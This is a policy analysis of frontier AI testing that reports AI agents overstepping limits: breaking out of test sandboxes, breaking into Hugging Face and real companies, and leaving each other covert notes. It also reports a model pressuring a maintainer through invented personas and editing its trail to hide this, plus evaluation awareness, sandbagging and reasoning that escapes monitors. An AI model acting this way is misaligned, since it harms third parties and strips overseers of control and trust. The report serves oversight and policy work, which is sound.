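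All of this evidence on effects concerns what models tend to do, so it casts doubt directly on propensity tests but much less on capability tests. In a capability evaluation, the tester openly asks for the dangerous act, so the model can only appear well behaved by refusing or failing. Awareness of being tested may even help the tester, because a model that thinks a hacking exercise is fake may be more willing to show what it can do. Anthropic found cases where an early version of Mythos 5.1 took a request to be a fake, meant to test whether it would refuse, and complied anyway.

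A capability score may be too low when a model both recognises the test and has some reason to do badly on it. Models increasingly recognise tests, but there is still little evidence that they have a reason to do badly.

### Why visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and testers read it for signs of bad faith. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from several companies and institutes, recommended this kind of monitoring but warned that it would miss some misbehaviour and that the opportunity might not last.

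*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), published by AISI in May 2026, drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight could weaken. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that this is now happening in the models AISI tests before release. Some of the changes came faster than AISI had expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

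The largest change is in how much a model can work out without writing anything down. AISI measured this with mathematics problems, estimating how long each would take a student who was good at competitions. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes with no written working, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings. Deciding to fail a test probably takes far less thought than a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a model could make that decision without leaving a trace.

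Recent models are also better at keeping specified content out of their written reasoning when AISI tells them to, but they still have difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without being told to.

AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off refused in 64% of episodes. When it did try to escape, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all episodes. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions.

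Models also showed test awareness in their written reasoning. Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor, so testers who announce monitoring may have less to read.

These trends seem to follow from ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models can reason better without writing if they predict text better after basic training or have some newer designs. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they improve, and AISI sees no sign that the trend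 will reverse by itself.

Visible reasoning is now much better evidence that a model is sandbagging, or failing on purpose, than that it isn't. If a model writes that it will fail on purpose, the tester should discard the score. The absence of such a statement tells the tester less than it did a year ago, so Anthropic's clean sample of 800 transcripts deserves less weight. Long agent tasks may still expose sandbagging that a question set would miss, because keeping up a plausible false performance over a long task is probably much harder than giving a wrong answer to a single question.

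### What standards could require

More realistic tests would give models fewer clues that they are being tested. Testers could copy the clutter of real work. They could also drop transcripts in which a model shows that it has noticed the test. In one study of its models' failures, Anthropic chose its main examples from transcripts in which the model didn't mention a test, but acknowledged that this was far from enough. Realism is also hard to achieve, as OpenClaw's identification of AISI shows, and the July 2026 AISI test showed that contact with the real world brings other dangers.

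The most realistic evidence comes from actual use, so tests before release can't draw on it. In its review of Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use, and it recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply.

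Further training has so far been the most reliable way to reveal hidden abilities, at least those that researchers have planted. It doesn't require testers to detect that the model is lying, and it also works when a developer has trained the model to fail. A standard could require developers to train a copy of the model on correct examples before the final test, then report the scores from before and after this training. Outside testers would need either permission to train the model or a way to check that the developer had done it properly.

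Reading a model's internal states could reveal what it leaves out of its reasoning. In one long simulated conversation, Mythos 5.1 supported a user who had become dependent on it. Nobody mentioned a test, but the readings suggested that the model was treating the exchange as a graded exercise. Anthropic gets such readings from a second system that turns internal activity into sentences, and that system can be wrong. Monitoring had already flagged most of the transcripts examined this way, so they don't show how common the behaviour is. Testers also need access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models rarely give outsiders.

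The easiest proposal to carry out is to publish awareness rates beside scores. Anthropic already reports several such measures, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance within its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But evaluators measure awareness differently. For Mythos 5.2, AISI reported a rate of 96% and Anthropic reported 43%. AISI counted every episode in which the model considered that it might be in a test, while Anthropic counted only those in which awareness was linked to a choice.

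The rate at which a model recognises tests would be far more useful with an estimate of how recognition affects its score. Testers could run the same tasks twice, telling the model plainly that it is being tested in only one of the runs, and publish both scores. With a success rate near 50%, they would need about 200 independent attempts in each condition to distinguish a ten-point gap from chance. Two equal scores wouldn't prove that the model was trying, because it might have recognised the test both times.

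## Can dangerous capabilities be tested without causing harm?

To measure a model's full hacking ability, testers give it working tools and perhaps an internet connection, and switch off the filters that would normally block an attack. The model can then also attack people who have nothing to do with the test. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that this had happened.

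### The break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic

In May 2026 OpenAI was training a research model it never intended to release. Its agents were meant to work separately and offline, but they could install software through a shared server. They began using it to leave one another notes, and then to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with a server outage in early July didn't know what it meant. They rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the notes, and hacking tests resumed.

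Within days the agents had found new ways to do both. While working on ExploitGym, a benchmark so hard that some tasks may have no known solution, they searched online for answers. Starting on 10 July, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI (2026) adds that they got into four accounts on other services.

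Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. That makes it hard to believe that OpenAI staged the break-in, though Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators suspected developers of staging such incidents to show off their products.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, all in test environments from the security company Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

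In one case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It identified the target as real in all four runs of that test but carried on. In another case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran before the registry removed it about an hour later. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used stolen credentials to get further into its systems. In the third, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real.

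The two victims that Anthropic reached first had noticed nothing, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a test has done no harm. Anthropic's search also missed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which the company found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

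Irregular's faulty set-up also let an OpenAI model break into a real website, again because a fictional target had the same name as the real one. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in on 4 August and wrote that Irregular had mentioned related incidents at other developers.

### AISI's test of Mythos 5

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs, in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on two cyber ranges. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

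Nine runs in 43 is 21%, but that rate is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others, and it also left accounts that later agents found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a login token that another developer's agent had left in the open.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

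The instructions were partly to blame. They listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and some that were off limits, but gave no rules for using the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible within the rules. But agents sometimes overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

Another possible explanation is that Mythos 5 mistook real people for characters in the exercise, since it called them "personas". To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack in a simulation. They took the model's summary of its work so far, added statements that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue. With more than about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm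 a real person and was out of bounds. Even with 16 additions, it attacked every time. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%, 95% confidence interval roughly 3% to 31%).

Mistaken identity therefore can't be the whole explanation. Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for treating people as fictional. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a human who uses Claude could have written that file. Five of the six other models in the comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they acknowledged, when asked, that an attack would do real harm. The exception, Opus 5.5, may have held back partly because it suspected a test. Such suspicion limits what a simulation can establish, and the researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra because it recognised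 the simulation too often.

The testers took anything from three days to about seven months to find what had happened:

| Tests | First known unsanctioned act | Discovery by the tester | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal tests and training | 12 May | Partly in late May, more fully from 19 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three cases | April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | 9 September |
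| AISI's test of seven models | 25 July | 28 July | 4 August |

AISI was the fastest, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. It was also somewhat lucky, because it had no monitoring designed to watch the test itself, and the agent's use of an anonymity network set off a general security alarm.

### Realism against containment

Removing internet access makes a test safer but less realistic, because a model that can't download a tool may fail a task it could do in a real attack. This precaution is also not enough on its own. In OpenAI's tests, the agents had no direct internet access but got out through an unknown flaw. A test of hacking ability therefore also tests the barriers around the model, which the tester has to build before knowing how capable the model is.

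Better elicitation can make this worse. Larger token budgets reveal more of a model's ability, but the OpenAI incident mainly involved agents that had already done a very large amount of reasoning. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their notes during the incident. Testers could remove impossible tasks and reward a model for stopping when it is stuck. But they also need some tasks that no current model can solve, or the benchmark will be too easy for the next model.

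Realism and containment don't always conflict, though. An agent that steals the answers gets a score that doesn't measure its ability, so keeping it away from them improves the test. In this case the theft did not raise the scores. Most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's marking program would accept, but kept going after reading a published description of a stricter marking scheme.

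Monitoring can also help protect against harm without lowering a score. Testers have to switch off filters that block attacks, but they can still watch what the agent does and stop it if it leaves the test. OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but did not run it on these evaluations. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that version with hindsight, and written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models will do.

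People disagree about how much clearer instructions would help. Anthropic thought Claude probably would not have gone on to the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get could make its model over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. But AISI's replay suggests that even a direct order sometimes fails, and a single failure in a thousand runs would still mean a break-in. Instructions are therefore worth improving but can't replace a barrier, and AISI (2026) likewise concluded that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

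Giving a model a false instruction can be worse than giving it none. Anthropic's models treated real companies as part of a game partly because the prompt wrongly ruled out any contact with the real world. Testers often make fictional targets look realistic so that models can't easily detect a test, but this also makes it harder for models to distinguish real targets from fictional ones.

### New rules for test environments

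AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work at the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that such access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI also added monitoring that can flag or block an action during a run, and promised to check that each task can be solved within the rules.

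OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning in every test where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

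By October OpenAI had also built offline environments for training and testing, and had set its strongest models to attack them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the results included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. It is better for a developer's own red team to find these weaknesses than for a model to find them during a test, but the results are a reason to doubt claims that a container is secure because nothing has escaped from it yet.

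The most general guidance so far is the Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November. It advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, to give the agent only short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke, and to practise emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The guidance is voluntary, like NIST's guidelines.

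Complete logs matter because they were the only way to find the older cases. AISI has searched about 40,000 of its past transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's missed case shows that keeping logs isn't enough if the tester doesn't know which runs had internet access.

Testers have no common deadline for reporting incidents to victims or to each other. Anthropic notified the affected organisations three days after it found the first three break-ins. AISI told OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol's actions six days after detecting the incident. In August OpenAI promised to review its arrangements with outside testers, including how they agree on scope, handle credentials, report incidents and decide when to stop.

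That list omits liability, the least developed part of the proposals. In the Irregular cases, one company built the environment, another supplied the model and the prompt, and a third was broken into. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, but that commitment doesn't cover compensation. A contract between developer and tester could settle who pays and require the tester to carry insurance. Otherwise, a victim may have to sue without knowing whose mistake caused the damage.

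### Does European law cover these tests?

The European Commission's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The questions concern the Hugging Face break-in and three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July. The office sent them because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report from 14 October.

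*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that formal proceedings could begin in December, though the decision may slip into January. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The proceedings would be the first formal cases under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which allow the Commission to impose large fines.

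*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests. The argument is strongest for OpenAI's research model, because the company never meant to release it. It is weaker for any model already on the market at the time of the incident, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

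The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and a break-in at a real company happens in the real world. However, the Act defines such testing as gathering data outside a laboratory or simulation, so a company could reply that its test was a simulation and the escape was an accident. The Commission may have a better argument, since the Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks from developing them, as well as from selling them. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt.

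A broad exemption would leave the Commission with little power over the tests most likely to go wrong, those run on new models with their safeguards off. A narrow exemption could discourage companies from searching their logs and publishing what they find, because each discovery might lead to a fine. The first victims in Anthropic's case learned of the break-ins only because the company searched its logs. A legal duty to report such incidents, with lower penalties for testers who report promptly, would make it riskier to stay silent than to report.

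## Where should the danger threshold lie, and who should set it?

Someone has to decide which test score calls for stronger precautions or a halt. AI companies have set most of these thresholds themselves, in policies they can rewrite. The EU and California instead use the size of a model's training run to decide which developers have extra duties. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set a threshold for hacking ability, and the government has kept it secret.

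### Computation, ability or harm

A compute threshold classifies a model by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, unless the developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and includes later fine-tuning in the total.

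By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in a model) for each token of training data. Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model that three institutes tested together in their first joint exercise, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That makes

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations,

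which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

A developer can calculate this total before training starts, and neither the tester's skill nor sandbagging by the model affects it. But it is a poor measure of danger. Methods improve, so the same ability takes less computation each year. If the amount needed halved every year, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations a little over three years from now would match one trained with 10²⁶ today. Davidson and colleagues estimated that many cheap techniques applied after training improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would. With that improvement, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations could perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ and still fall outside the main Californian rules. Larger token budgets don't count towards the total either.

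A capability threshold is based on a measure closer to the danger. But a model can't be scored until it exists, and the score depends on how much effort the testers put in and whether the model performs as well as it can. Capability thresholds are also hard to write into law, because the tests become too easy as models improve. For example, AISI's short hacking tasks became too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, so a threshold based on them could not distinguish it from a much stronger model.

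Estimated harm is what people care about, and it is the hardest of the three to measure. Suppose ten criminal groups a year attempt an attack that would do $1 billion of damage, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 1% to 2%. The model then adds $100 million a year in expected damage. If only one group tries, it adds $10 million, and if a hundred try, it adds $1 billion. A capability test can help to estimate the change from 1% to 2%, but not the number of groups.

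Computation doesn't measure danger, as critics say, but this matters less when a law uses it only to decide who has to run tests. A computation threshold is easy to apply and hard to dispute. Its main drawback is that a dangerous model can fall below it, which is why the EU lets the Commission add smaller models to its list. Nobody has a good argument that computation alone should decide whether a model is safe to release.

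### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe their thresholds in words, not scores. In short form, they compare as follows:

| Developer | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with "basic technical backgrounds" in making and using known weapons; a separate, higher threshold for novel weapons | No formal threshold as of May 2025, only a promise to investigate |
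| OpenAI, "High" (April 2025) | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets novices create known threats | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks |
| OpenAI, "Critical" (April 2025) | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on that scale |

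Anthropic and OpenAI set similar thresholds for known biological weapons, both based on what a model enables people to do. Google bases its thresholds on harm, so a tester needs a risk model to apply them. None of the three policies specifies how much help counts as "significant", "meaningful" or "severe".

AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks companies' safety practices, quotes OpenAI's definition in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The definition measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. This is unusually careful, because a company that compared each model with the tools of the day might never reach its threshold. Suppose the threshold is a gain of 10 percentage points in novices' success rate, and each new model adds 3 points. The fourth model would cross the threshold if measured from a fixed starting point, but no model would cross it if each were compared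 with the one before.

The moving comparison is also defensible, because holding back a model prevents very little if anyone can already download an equally capable one. Reflection made this kind of comparison when it tested Beam against Kimi K3. But every developer can do the same in turn, pointing to the others' models, while the total danger keeps rising.

All three companies have changed their thresholds. OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, had four levels of risk. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has only High and Critical, and covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list and reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

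Google's cyber threshold of February 2025 was met if a model's help cut the cost of a high-impact attack by at least a factor of ten. The September version replaced that figure with expected harm, which is closer to what matters, but outsiders could at least have tried to check a tenfold cost reduction.

Anthropic has revised its policy most often. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The company originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger, but version 3.0 changed that. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the company's main reason as a collective action problem, in which the risk depends on what every frontier developer does and a company that slowed down alone would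 lose the lead to less responsible ones. Anthropic also conceded that it had hoped fixed thresholds would give the whole industry clear points at which to act, but had found a "zone of ambiguity".

The argument about rivals is plausible, but any developer can make it. If they all do, no company's threshold will stop anything, which is a good reason for someone other than the companies to set the threshold.

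On 26 May 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Two weeks later it released Mythos 5, which it judged to fall short of that threshold. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic changed the threshold to suit the model, and the company published a marked-up copy so that anyone could compare the wording. But a developer that revises its own threshold just before a release will always be asked whether it did so to suit the model, whatever its motive.

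### When a test can't rule out the danger

Suppose a company sets its threshold at success on 50% of a large pool of expert-level tasks. It tries a new model once on each of 100 tasks, and the model completes 42. The standard error is √(0.42 × 0.58 / 100) ≈ 0.049, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 52%, which includes the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 50% would complete 42 or fewer tasks about 7% of the time.

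Whether the company should act depends on who has the burden of proof. If it has to act only when the test shows that the model is over the threshold, the whole interval must lie above 50%, which takes a score of at least 60. If it has to act unless the test shows that the model is under the threshold, it can hold off only when the score is 40 or less. For scores from 41 to 59, the company has to act under the second rule but not under the first.

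The burden of proof also affects how well companies test. A company that acts only on proof of danger benefits from a small, imprecise test. With 25 tasks, it could carry on until the model scored 72%. A company that has to prove safety has a reason to pay for a better test, because a score of 42% on 150 tasks would be just low enough to rule out 50%.

Adding tasks reduces only the error due to chance. With 1,000 tasks and the same score, the interval would narrow to about 39% to 45%, and the company might feel safe. But the interval doesn't account for larger token budgets. If each doubling of the budget added 5 points, as it roughly did in AISI's example, an attacker who used four times as many tokens would score about 52%.

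Since 2025 the leading companies have mostly accepted the burden of proving safety. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let a model keep the lower level of protection only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter protections against biological and chemical weapons because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, as it had for earlier models, though it had not established that the model had done so. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, also without definitive evidence that it could help a novice do severe harm. Google sets early warning levels below its thresholds, and in August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the early warning level for weapons of mass destruction.

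A year later, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to a much higher threshold. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and experts' assessments. Under OpenAI's framework, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release and a Critical one also needs them during development, so being unable to rule out a capability has greater consequences at the Critical level.

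Precaution is right when a test can't exclude a catastrophe, but it has drawbacks. Filters block harmless work along with attacks. If the result for every new model is "cannot rule out," the threshold also stops distinguishing between models, and attention moves to the next threshold up, where the same uncertainty returns.

Companies don't always err on the side of caution when they are unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. In 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections because it was unclear whether a model had crossed the threshold for known weapons. It was later less sure that Mythos 5 fell short of the novel weapons threshold than it had been about earlier models, but it still concluded that the model did. A threshold gives little assurance unless the policy also states in advance how much doubt is enough to trigger it.

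### Executive Order 14409

The US government's threshold comes from an order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic revealed what Mythos Preview could do. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. It also required them to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

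The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead this work. The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency within the Department of Defense, makes the determination after consulting other officials. The Commerce Department serves only as a consultant, through NIST, even though CAISI has experience testing models. The threshold concerns only hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help someone build a biological weapon unless that model was also good at hacking.

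The order also called for a voluntary framework, under which a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early, such as operators of critical infrastructure. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the 30 days as coming before public release. In the order's text, they come before release to the trusted partners, which could be well before public release.

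Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the president could not have created a licensing system without a new law or an existing power, and the order invokes no such power. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order nevertheless creates what a compulsory system would need most, a government test of when a model has become dangerous.

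According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the arrangement could fail if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered frontier model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The order doesn't define the term and provides no new money. Collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would also give hackers an attractive target.

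### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, the government took much stronger action under a different power. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. As with their November successors, Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and restricted access. On 12 June the company received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls this the first known use of American export controls on a specific frontier model.

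According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government described its evidence only verbally. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, writes that officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic's fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

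Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. All eight models it tried could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. So the Amazon report was evidence about Fable 5's safeguards, but by Anthropic's account, the abilities it revealed were already available elsewhere.

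This comparison is strong evidence that the demonstration was not dangerous, but weaker evidence that the bypass was harmless, because a method that gets one blocked answer out of a model may get others. Anthropic replied that thousands of hours of testing by the company, AISI, the US government and others had found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account. The government has not published its own evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether officials misread the report or knew something more.

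Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts more ordinary programming work. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the two sides as being in a fragile truce.

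The episode showed that nobody had agreed on how bad a jailbreak must be before someone withdraws the model, although companies had written down how capable a model must be before it needs protection. Anthropic argued that if a single narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, no frontier developer could release anything. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale that scores a jailbreak on four points: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first point. A government that measured against a fixed baseline, as OpenAI does in biology, might score it higher.

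### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. On 4 August they went over it at the White House with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the same day that the administration would not publish it. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the administration still had not published it as of mid-October.

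Outsiders know about the rules from people who were briefed or who spoke to them. According to Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, a covered model is one that is closed, has state-of-the-art abilities and presents a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said that the last two terms had no clear definition. Companies should submit models as close to their final form as possible. Testing a near-final model makes the result more relevant, as AISI's two checkpoints of Mythos Preview showed, but leaves less time to fix problems. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment where even the company's own staff would have limited access. This could reduce the danger from internal use, which a review tied to public release usually misses.

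Models with published weights appear to fall outside the framework. If so, the framework leaves out the Chinese releases that most worry US officials, though their developers were always unlikely to join a voluntary American review. American companies that publish weights are unsure whether they may take part, and some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

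Critics also dispute how voluntary the process is. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it limited access to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the wider launch followed in July after the administration approved it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI could hardly refuse because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the opposite side of politics, reached much the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). OpenAI agreed to the request, and nobody has shown that officials threatened it. But a company that knows the government can switch off a rival's product overnight has a strong reason to cooperate, whatever Section 3(c) provides.

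### The case for secret thresholds, and the case against

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test itself, because developers could train on published tasks and attackers could use a detailed list of the attacks that the NSA considers most serious. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) accepts that keeping the benchmark secret may be partly unavoidable. There is also an argument for keeping the threshold secret, because a developer who knew it could adjust a model to score just below it.

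That argument doesn't fit the American arrangement well. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials may share the classified threshold with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The companies with a reason to game the threshold may therefore learn it, while most people who might notice a mistake in it won't.

Secrecy about the procedure is even harder to defend. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and an official told Axios only that the government doesn't "broadcast" everything unclassified. Publishing who decides, how long a review takes and how a company can object would not help anyone attack a computer. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling". Stan (2026) reports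 in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition from the left and the right was asking the government to publish the framework.

The most concrete harm is to companies that haven't been briefed. A small developer can't tell whether its next model will be covered or what a review involves, and Semafor noted that such firms would face a complicated choice about joining. Allies face similar uncertainty, as Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner. This matters to AISI because it also tests American models before release.

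The Center for American Progress worries about favouritism, such as a president approving one company's model and holding back a competitor's, though it has no evidence that this has happened. Under a secret standard, outsiders could not tell a biased decision from a sound one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a related concern about honest mistakes, since the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes outside assessors as a check.

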